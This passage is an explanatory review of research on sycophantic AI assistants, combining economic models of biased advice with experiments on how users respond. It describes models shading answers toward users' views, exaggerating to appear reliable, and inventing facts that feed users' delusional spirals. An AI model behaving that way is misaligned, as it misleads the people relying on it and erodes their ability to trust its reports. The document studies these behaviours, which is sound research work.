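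The company advertises a precision of β_H, but the user does not know whether the model's precision in their domain is β_H or a lower figure, β_L. Precision is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an honest estimate gives to the model's evidence instead of the user's prior. A model with precision β_H reports its honest estimate. For a model with precision β_L, the company commits in advance to a publicly known rule that turns the model's estimate into an answer.

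The company wants the user to believe that the model is as good as advertised. It maximizes the user's average log odds that this is true, measured after the user reads the answer and, in some cases, checks it against the truth. Cheng and Reshidi justify this objective by arguing that users leave an assistant once the evidence convinces them that it is less reliable than advertised.

Their main numerical case has a domain precision of 0.3 and an advertised precision of 0.97. To put it on a familiar scale, suppose the user expects 40 and the prior has a standard deviation of 20. The two kinds of model would then differ in two ways if both answered honestly:

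| | Model as advertised | Actual model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of its answers around 40 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Standard deviation of the truth around its answer | 3.5 | 16.7 |

The better model gives bolder answers, and they land closer to the truth. The company's loss has three parts, which reflect these differences:

loss = KL(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α(Y − T)²]/(2v)

In the first part, Q is the distribution of the model's answers and P is the distribution of answers from a model as good as advertised. The relative entropy, KL(Q‖P), measures how much the two differ. This part matters even if the user never checks anything, because an answer that the weaker model gives more often than the better one is evidence that the user has the weaker model.

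The second part is the cost of being less precise. The symbol α is the probability that the user checks an answer, and E means an average over answers. D₀ is the average fall in the log odds from one check when the model answers honestly:

D₀ = ½ [R − 1 − ln R], where R = (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H)

In the numerical case, R is 23.3 and D₀ is 9.6, so an average check does as much damage as dividing the odds by about 15,000. This is because a model as good as advertised would rarely miss by more than 7 points, while over a third of the time the actual model misses by more than 15 points.

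The third part is the penalty for distortion. T is the model's own estimate, Y is the answer it gives, and v is the variance of the truth around an answer from the better model. Moving Y away from T will likely put it farther from the truth, which counts against the model if the user checks.

### Exaggeration under constant checking

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company can't affect the second part of the loss. It has to balance looking like the better model against the cost of distortion. Looking like the better model means giving more widely spread answers, so the company stretches every estimate away from the user's prior by the same factor:

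| Share of answers the user checks | Stretch factor | Answer when the model's estimate is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 58.0 |
| 25% | 1.19 | 51.9 |
| All | 1.06 | 50.6 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. If an honest model starts to exaggerate slightly, the gain is proportional to the exaggeration and the loss is proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration is always worthwhile. Cheng and Reshidi prove more generally that complete honesty is not optimal for the company under any pattern of checking.

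### Sycophancy under selective checking

Suppose that users check surprising answers more often. This may be a habit, but it can also be sensible. An employee who takes the blame only for errors that lead to a change of plan has more reason to check advice that recommends a change.

The company can now avoid some checks by giving answers closer to what the user expects. In effect, it still imitates the better model, but reduces the target frequency of each answer according to how often users check it, multiplying that frequency by exp(−D₀α) before rescaling.

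In the numerical case, the checking rate is zero for an answer that exactly matches the user's expectation, about 2% for one 2 points away, 12% at 5 points and 23% at 10 points, and it levels off at 25%. For a very surprising answer, exp(−D₀α) is only 0.09. An honest model with a precision of 0.3 already gives answers close to 40 more often than the better model would, but after the adjustment, the company's target has 2.4 times as much weight right at 40 as honest answers would.

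The company therefore moves many answers toward the user's expectation. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical solution, it does this to estimates within about 15 points of that expectation, about 85% of the total. It exaggerates the rest, because at that distance a bolder answer attracts hardly any extra checks.

The pattern depends on where the checking rate rises. If users checked more only when advice was some distance from their expectations, the model would exaggerate small surprises, shade medium ones and exaggerate large ones.

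When the advertised precision is this high, a small difference in checking can be enough to produce sycophancy. Suppose users check every very surprising answer and 90% of the answers that match their expectations. Cheng and Reshidi's condition for sycophancy still holds, provided the checking rate rises steeply enough between those two levels. If the company advertised a precision of only 0.5, D₀ would be 0.03, and no pattern of checking would meet the condition. Although the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the contrast shows how much the theory depends on the company advertising high precision.

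Cheng and Reshidi prove a stronger result for advertised precision close to 1. The model then shades its answers toward the user's view throughout any given range of estimates where checking rises with surprise. The reason is similar to the one for exaggeration. A small move toward the user's view reduces the chance of a check in proportion to the move, while the added error grows with the square of the move. The gain from resembling the better model still favors bolder answers, but at this precision it is negligible compared with the damage from a check.

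### Differences between topics

Cheng and Reshidi designed their theory partly to explain why sycophancy varies by topic. It predicts that sycophancy becomes rare as the model's precision approaches either zero or the advertised level. A model with almost no information would reveal this by always answering close to the prior, so it has to exaggerate. A model that is nearly as precise as advertised loses very little from a check, so it has little incentive to avoid one. With the advertised precision fixed, sycophancy should therefore be most common on topics where the model is moderately reliable.

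The gap between advertised and actual precision doesn't by itself predict how common sycophancy will be. Advertising higher precision widens the gap and makes sycophancy more common, because checks become more damaging. Lowering the model's actual precision also widens the gap, but eventually makes sycophancy less common.

A separate prediction is that, if the advertised precision is high enough, the model will shade its answers more on a topic with a domain precision of 0.3 than on one with 0.6. Shading is measured here as an average, relative to the spread of honest answers. The variance that remains after an honest answer is 2.3 times the variance of honest answers on the first topic and 0.67 times on the second. The prediction assumes that users check equally surprising answers equally often on both topics, and that they sometimes check even answers they expected.

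Some evidence shows that sycophancy varies by topic. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which a user claimed expertise and asserted a wrong answer. Models adopted the wrong answer more often on questions of international law than on elementary mathematics. Ranaldi and Pucci found more sycophancy on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer.

Other theories can explain the same differences. Raters probably find legal errors harder to spot than arithmetic errors, so a version of Prendergast's theory also predicts more agreement on law. The base model may also be less certain about law, in which case it would produce more agreeing answers for preference training to reinforce.

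There is also little evidence that users check answers the way the theory requires. *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 paper on how people rely on chatbots for information, hypothesizes that users' existing attitudes toward conversational AI affect whether they check. If a user's checking depended only on these attitudes and not on the answer, it would be constant in Cheng and Reshidi's sense, and the theory would predict exaggeration.

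*What's the Difference?* (2026) reports an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI advice. When the AI contradicted them, participants kept their own diagnosis in 176 trials, with slightly less confidence, and switched to the AI's suggestion in 148. They clearly reacted differently to contradiction and confirmation, but the results cover their choices and confidence, not how often they checked.

No one has yet directly tested Cheng and Reshidi's theory, published in December 2026. One test would train assistants on simulated users who cannot tell how reliable the assistant is and who stop using it once they doubt it. Some of these users would check all answers equally often, and others would check surprising answers more often. The theory predicts exaggeration with the first group and, if the difference in checking is large enough, shading with the second.

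Researchers could also look for exaggeration in existing assistants. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, when a source tailors its answers to each user, those answers are never further from the user's view than the evidence is. Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts that they sometimes will be, especially on topics where the assistant has very little information.

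## How users interpret advice that may be sycophantic

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver allows for the sender's bias and so is not misled on average. Recent experiments give conflicting evidence about how well users allow for an assistant's sycophancy.

### What agreement and disagreement reveal

Suppose a user thinks the answer to a question is A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and tells the assistant so. The assistant has evidence that points to the right answer 90% of the time. With probability q, the sycophantic share, it ignores this evidence and says A to please the user. Otherwise it reports what the evidence shows.

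Suppose the assistant is sycophantic in half of cases (q = 0.5) and always says A in those cases. In the other half, it says A 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true. Overall, it says A 95% of the time if A is true and 55% of the time if B is true. The likelihood ratio of agreement, which measures how strongly agreement favors A over B, is therefore 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. With an honest assistant, it would be 0.9/0.1, or 9.

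Disagreement keeps its full weight. The assistant says B only when it reports its evidence, which happens 45% of the time if B is true and 5% of the time if A is true. The likelihood ratio in favor of B is still 9. Applying Bayes' rule for several values of q gives:

| Sycophantic share (q) | Belief in A after agreement | Belief in A after disagreement | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
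| 0 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0.70 | (never happens) | 0% |

An informed user should therefore give little weight to agreement and much more to disagreement. A naive user, who assumes that q is zero, raises their belief in A from 0.70 to 0.95 after hearing agreement, although at q = 0.5 the agreement is right only 80% of the time. Averaged over both possible answers, the naive user's belief in A rises from 0.70 to 0.83, while the informed user's stays at 0.70.

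An informed user can take disagreement at face value only if the assistant never disagrees just to look reliable. If it sometimes exaggerates for that reason, as Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts, the user should discount its disagreement as well as its agreement.

### Subtracting the expected slant

When the answer is a number, an informed user can subtract the slant they expect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the assistant adds a fixed push, β, toward whichever side the user favors. The user doesn't know β exactly but knows its average, β̄. After hearing the message m, the user's estimate is

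a = (1 − w)μ + w(m − β̄d)

Here μ is the user's prior mean, and d is 1 for a user who leans high and −1 for one who leans low. The weight on the advice, w, is larger when the assistant's evidence is accurate and its sycophancy is predictable. The assistant's objective depends only on the advice it gives, so unlike a strategic sender, it doesn't slant its advice further when the user corrects for sycophancy.

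Suppose one user expects 40 and another expects 80, the assistant's evidence points to 60, and w is 0.5. Both users expect the assistant to shift its answer by 10 toward their own expectation. If they are right, the first hears 50, the second hears 70, and both correct what they hear to 60. They end up at 50 and 70, so the gap between them falls from 40 to 20. If the shift is really 20, they hear 40 and 80, correct these to 50 and 70, and end up at 45 and 75, so the gap falls only to 30.

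In general, if the gap between the users starts at Δμ,

change in the gap = w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

Only the unexpected part of the push, β − β̄, affects the gap. Advice narrows the gap between users on average, however large a push they expect, but narrows it less when the assistant is more sycophantic than they expect. This can happen because the assistant is unusually sycophantic or because users underestimate how sycophantic an ordinary assistant is.

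Naive users can also converge. If the two users in the example expected no push and the actual push were 10, the gap between them would still fall from 40 to 30. It would grow only if the push were more than half the original gap. With proportional shading it could never grow, because each message lies between the user's view and the evidence. So advice that brings people's views closer together doesn't prove that they allow for sycophancy.

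### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Besides measuring how sycophantic an ordinary chatbot is, Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment tested whether its advice drives people apart. The 1,500 participants each faced ten of the 30 tasks, which social scientists use to study decisions. In one they divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, in another they shared money with a stranger, and in another they estimated a tax bill. After saying which way they were leaning, they did one of three things before deciding:

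- They went straight to the decision.
- They talked for up to four minutes to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT.
- They talked to a more sycophantic version, with instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Without a chat, the choices of participants who leaned opposite ways differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% of its arguments supporting that leaning, reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

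The ordinary chatbot was estimated to make people converge in 25 of the 30 tasks. Divergence was at least marginally significant only in the task about what two bags of coffee were worth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to make people diverge. They had first answered a survey question about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have primed them to expect harm.

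The chatbot seems to have helped mainly by supplying information. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, but they did not converge more in longer conversations, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain the effect.

The evidence that participants corrected for sycophancy is weaker. Convergence fell with the more sycophantic chatbot, as the model predicts when users do not expect the slant, but that chatbot also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they knew what slant to expect. But they also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight.

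Supporting and opposing arguments also had about the same influence on choices. If participants had reasoned as in the two-state example, opposing arguments should have had more influence. Equal influence is consistent with users either subtracting a constant or making no correction.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies to see whether other assistants are more sycophantic. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none matched the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024. The comparison covers only first replies to short messages, so it can't show how these models behave in long conversations or when they remember a user's opinions.

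### Long conversations

In a long conversation, what the user says affects the evidence they receive next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts out evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds.

In each round the user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then sees two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability q, it gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly. The simulation counts as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer.

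A naive user treats every reply as an honest report, so each one shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 toward either the falsehood or the truth. A spiral takes only twelve more replies supporting the falsehood than supporting the truth. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate rises with q and reaches 50% when every reply is sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user said, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level of q above zero, so the feedback between user and chatbot adds to the harm from false information.

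True facts can mislead a naive user too. Only 40% of the facts favor the falsehood, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of any two does. A fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore support a false opinion with a true fact in 64% of the rounds where the user voices it. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, the chatbot's true statements will on average make them more confident in it.

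Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works but not the value of q, and learns about both q and the question from its replies. Spirals become much rarer. If the chatbot can invent facts, spirals are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when q is between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of q, the user soon notices the constant agreement and stops trusting the chatbot. Sycophancy is harder to detect in a chatbot limited to true facts, which causes significantly more spirals than an impartial one when q is 0.2 or higher.

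Suppose a user starts at 50–50, understands how the chatbot works and updates by Bayes' rule. Probability theory then limits the chance that this user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of q they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that such small risks to informed users still matter when a billion people use chatbots, but naive users face most of the danger in their simulations.

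An informed user should interpret repeated agreement according to their beliefs about q. In the two-state example, suppose the assistant looks at fresh evidence each time and agrees ten times in a row. If the user knows that each reply has a separate 50% chance of being sycophantic, their belief in A rises from 0.70 to more than 0.99. If the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be always honest or always sycophantic, their belief rises only to 0.76, which is lower than the 0.80 after a single agreement, because an honest assistant with 90% accuracy would probably have disagreed at least once.

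Real users may reason less well than this. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. Two of these people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral into delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots in the conversations it examined ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. Such logs don't establish whether the chatbots' messages caused the delusions.

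### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths study a similar problem in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule about numbers and guesses that the numbers go up by two. The assistant offers 8-10-12, which seems to confirm the guess. But if the assistant would have given a fitting example for any guess, this example is no evidence about which guess is right.

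They prove a general version of this for users whose chance of stating each hypothesis equals their belief in it, and who then treat the assistant's examples as independent evidence. On average, the exchange doesn't change such users' belief in each hypothesis, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But a person who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis becomes steadily more confident in it.

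To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received new numbers from a chatbot. Its instructions varied:

| How the chatbot chose new numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
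|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To fit the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants found the rule about as rarely with the chatbot that had no special instructions as with the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. With another version, which praised participants but had no instructions about choosing numbers, 11.8% found the rule. Success rates could therefore be low without praise, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

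Random sequences gave participants fresh information about the rule, so the difference between 29.5% and 5.9% measures how much worse participants did with the ordinary chatbot than with an unbiased source. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show that the chatbot left participants worse off than no help would have. Batista and Griffiths also note that the chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples of it, in which case its behavior need not come from a learned preference for agreement.

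### Advice about personal conflicts

An assistant can also affirm a person's actions rather than their factual claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

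Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares those who received affirmation with those who received criticism:

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
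|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

These experiments compare two opposite slants. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Much of the difference in results may therefore come from the criticism. In the two-state example with q = 0.5, disagreement moves an informed user's belief by 0.49 and agreement by only 0.10. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge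 that they had no neutral version, and say that participants often read neutral replies as affirmation.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that Cheng and colleagues' figures overstate the harm of sycophancy compared with neutral advice, but it doesn't contradict their findings, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right or being unwilling to apologize.

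In a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. Those assigned a sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those assigned a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not differ.

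Cheng and colleagues also provide evidence about whether people notice sycophancy. Participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, affirmation had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. We would expect this if they thought q was low and so took agreement as strong evidence. But people may also call an adviser objective because they find its reply convincing.

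### Why the results differ

The studies make different comparisons. In the two-state example, a user without advice chooses A and is right 70% of the time. With advice, both naive and informed users choose A after agreement and B after disagreement:

| Adviser | Correct choices | Naive user's confidence after agreement | Share of agreements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | – |
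| Sycophantic half the time | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Honest | 90% | 95% | 95% |

A sycophantic adviser can be better than none but worse than an honest one, and can also make users overconfident. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people made better choices with a sycophantic chatbot's advice than with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths found that people made fewer discoveries with such a chatbot than with an unbiased source.

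In the table, naive and informed users make the same choices, but the naive ones are far too confident, so a study that measured only choices would miss the difference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice increased participants' overall confidence in their choices but did not make people with opposite leanings more confident in their own side. Even when it doesn't change a choice, overconfidence could do harm later, for example if it stopped someone from seeking a second opinion.

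The quality of the adviser's information may matter even more. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could explain tax brackets or the risks of a stock fund, but in a personal conflict an assistant usually has only one side's account. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the instructions also determined the verdict in advance.

If the evidence in the two-state example were no better than a coin toss and the user still trusted it, the user would be right 60% of the time with the half-sycophantic adviser and 50% of the time with the honest one, compared with 70% without advice. Sycophantic advice would lead to fewer mistakes than honest advice would, because the user would hear useless disagreement less often, but it would also make unjustified confidence more common.

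Repetition can make these problems worse. If an assistant agrees three times on the basis of one piece of evidence, a naive user may count that evidence three times. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only a few minutes on each task, so their beliefs had little chance to build up in the way Chandra and colleagues simulate.

The 30 tasks probably also miss some of the ways people hold beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity is involved. They cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues on four polarized political issues, in which standard models did not change attitudes but more explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models sometimes did.

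Given these differences, both sides may be right about the cases they studied. Conlon and Schwardmann have the best evidence on how ordinary AI advice affects everyday decisions, because they used many tasks and a group without AI. The other studies give good reasons to expect more harm when an assistant has little independent information and the user keeps returning to the same belief. A decisive experiment would give people the same advice, tell them different true facts about how often the assistant agrees regardless of the evidence, and measure their choices and confidence over many exchanges.

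### Do users want more sycophancy?

Companies have more reason to build sycophantic assistants if users prefer them. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, participants who received affirmation rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher than those who received criticism, and trusted it 8–9% more. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

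In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this was only marginally significant. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so this experiment measured demand for extra sycophancy, whereas the other two compared sycophancy with neutral or critical advice.

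In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be more sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-focused version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default.

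In a separate test of factual questions with repeated pressure from a user, the accuracy-focused version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version. But how often people changed their opinions on the policy questions did not differ significantly between versions.

Together, these results suggest that users like a moderate amount of agreement and that current assistants already provide about as much as users want. Mullainathan and Shleifer's demand model also implies that customers prefer a limited amount of slant. The evidence that preference peaks at a moderate level is still weak, because Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a modest preference for extra sycophancy.

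It is also unclear whether people are responding to a chatbot's agreement or its tone. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-focused version's tone rather than its willingness to disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three chatbots the same instructions about tone, and most people still chose the sycophantic one.

People may prefer an agreeable assistant because they enjoy agreement or because they take it as a sign of good advice. The reasons participants gave in Ibrahim and colleagues' study support the first explanation. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. If people do prefer agreement because they enjoy it, teaching them to recognize sycophancy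 might correct their beliefs without making them want it less.

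## Where a trained language model differs from a strategic sender

Crawford and Sobel's adviser knows the truth, wants a particular action from the client and chooses each message with the client's reaction in mind. A language model generates its answers from weights fixed in training, before the conversation began. It may not have access to the truth, and the people who rated its answers in training were mostly not its present users. Its replies contain praise and tone as well as information. These differences undermine different conclusions of the theory, and some matter less than they appear to.

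### A fixed policy is not yet a commitment

In economics, a sender is committed to a policy only if the policy is fixed in advance and the receiver knows it. Training fixes how a model will respond to any prompt, but it doesn't ensure that users know the policy. We therefore shouldn't expect training alone to remove the vagueness of cheap talk.

Suppose a company with a constant bias of 0.12 trains its model to report the state exactly, and users cannot observe the training. If users believe the reports, the company would gain by training the model to add 0.12 instead, because users would still believe them. Users who foresee this have no reason to take the reports at face value. More generally, a company that chooses its policy in secret does best by choosing the message it prefers for each state, which is what a cheap-talk sender does after learning the state. The equilibria are therefore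 the same, and fixing the policy before the state is known makes no difference unless users can see the policy.

The policies of deployed models are partly visible, because researchers test models after release and companies publish documents about how their models should behave. However, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither OpenAI's model specification nor Anthropic's constitution clearly addresses subtle forms of sycophancy such as selective framing and omission. Policies can also change within days, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025.

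A fully visible policy can still be dishonest. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender publicly commits to a policy. Suppose an adviser earns a commission on every sale, and a client will buy a fund if it is at least 50% likely to suit them but initially puts the chance at 30%. With cheap talk, where the adviser makes no such commitment, the adviser would recommend the fund in every case, so the client would ignore the advice and not buy.

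An adviser who committed to honesty would make a sale 30% of the time. The adviser can raise this to 60% by committing to recommend the fund whenever it suits the client and in three-sevenths of the cases where it doesn't. Half of the recommendations are then right, which is just enough to make the client buy, but the client is no better off than without an adviser.

Commitment removes the vagueness of cheap talk for only some senders. A company with a constant bias or a moderate preference for agreement would commit to honesty, but the company in Cheng and Reshidi's model commits to a distorted policy because it wants to look reliable.

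### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models communicate in intervals when a prompt gives them a bias. In each trial, a model received a state between 0 and 1, the size of the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximize its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. Across these prompts and others described below, they collected 39,569 messages from eight models, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt.

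The researchers measured how much of the uncertainty about the state each model's messages removed, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation:

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

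The models reported the state plus the bias, θ + b, almost exactly, rather than communicating in intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of θ + b. Telling a model to maximize its payoff had almost the same effect as telling it to be honest.

Adding the bias b to each figure is the best strategy when the client takes every figure at face value. But the receiver in this study was a statistical procedure, fitted to the messages afterward, that subtracted the bias, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. Reporting intervals would still have increased the sender's average loss, so the models' failure to use them is not evidence of either honesty or poor strategy.

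Some of the models could name the equilibrium's intervals when the prompt included the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%. Two other reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so less often, and the four non-reasoning models almost never did.

A reasoning model could have recalled the formula from its training data or fitted intervals to whatever number the prompt gave. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested the second possibility by stating a number too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave a correct equilibrium interval in 9–35% of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%.

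These models therefore do not send the vague messages that the theory predicts, at least when their bias is explicit and constant. They behave more like the mechanical rules considered earlier, which a user who knows the rule can undo. It is unclear whether the same holds for a bias acquired in training, since that bias varies between prompts and the user is not told its size.

### Learning to communicate without intentions

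Game theory may apply to a language model even if the model has no intentions. Condorelli and Furlan (2023) give a reason to think so in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, where they had two very simple learning programs play the Crawford–Sobel game, one as sender and the other as receiver.

There were six states, six messages and eleven actions. The sender program kept a table of the estimated payoff of each message in each state, and the receiver kept a similar table of actions. After every round, each program moved the relevant estimate toward the payoff it had just received. Both tried many options at first and gradually settled on the ones with the highest estimates. Neither program represented the other's aims or reasoned about its strategy.

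Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Most ended very close to an equilibrium. Messages became less informative as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game.

One exception was that the programs reached complete honesty only when the bias was nearly zero, although it is an equilibrium for any bias below 0.1 because the states are too far apart for a small lie. Another was that when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver could end up worse off than if it had ignored every message, and the sender better off. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

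Strategic communication can therefore arise from rewards alone, without intentions. But these two programs learned together, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds, and each kept adjusting to the other's current behavior. Language models and their users do not normally learn this way.

Two papers disagree about how much people reveal in laboratory versions of the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that people often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows, while Condorelli and Furlan say that people usually reveal slightly less. Both cite the same 2006 experiment by Cai and Wang, whose paper has a title beginning with "Overcommunication", which fits the first account.

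### Training on one audience and answering another

An equilibrium requires each side's strategy to fit the other's. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* that the theory doesn't explain whether or how the two sides reach one. Raters or past users shape a language model's answers, but other people have to interpret them, and nothing ensures that they expect the right amount of bias.

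The conclusion that receivers are right on average does not hold for a trained language model. Conlon and Schwardmann's model accounts for this by separating the bias users expect from the actual bias. Users who expect too little bias are misled, and those who expect too much overcorrect.

With repeated retraining, a company and its users could adapt to each other, but they would not necessarily reach a stable outcome. Suppose the company wants users' beliefs shaded toward their expectations by λ = 0.2, the truth is 60, and the user expects 40. The first version of the model reports 56. Once users learn to correct for this, the company trains a second version that reports 52.8, which they initially interpret as 56. After they adapt again, a third version reports 50.2. Each release misleads users until they adapt, and the reports move closer and closer to what the user already expected.

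This escalation happens only if training rewards what users end up believing. A thumbs-up usually rewards the answer itself, just as pay rewards the worker's report in Prendergast's theory of yes-men. For language models trained on ratings, his theory is therefore probably a better guide than cheap-talk theory.

Private conversation also removes a possible check on the sender. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Farrell and Gibbons in which one sender addresses two receivers and can sometimes be honest in public but not in private. Suppose an assistant gains equally from telling an enthusiast that fasting works and from telling a skeptic that it doesn't. In separate conversations, it can tell each what they want to hear. If both read the same statement, pleasing one displeases the other, so even a slight preference for accuracy is enough to make the assistant honest.

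In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models adjust their answers to the person who will read them. They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. The user then endorsed a wrong option. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. Others said that only an independent grader would see it.

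The models followed the user's wrong suggestion about as often whether or not the user received the reply. They could distinguish the two cases, because they did so correctly in a separate task where the number of points depended on the difference.

A sender who agrees in order to please the listener has no reason to agree when the listener will never hear the answer, so the result is evidence against the idea that these models work out how to please the present user. It is compatible with a habit they acquired when training rewarded approval. The test may have missed some attempts to please, because every prompt said that only factual correctness would affect the score.

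### When changing an answer is justified

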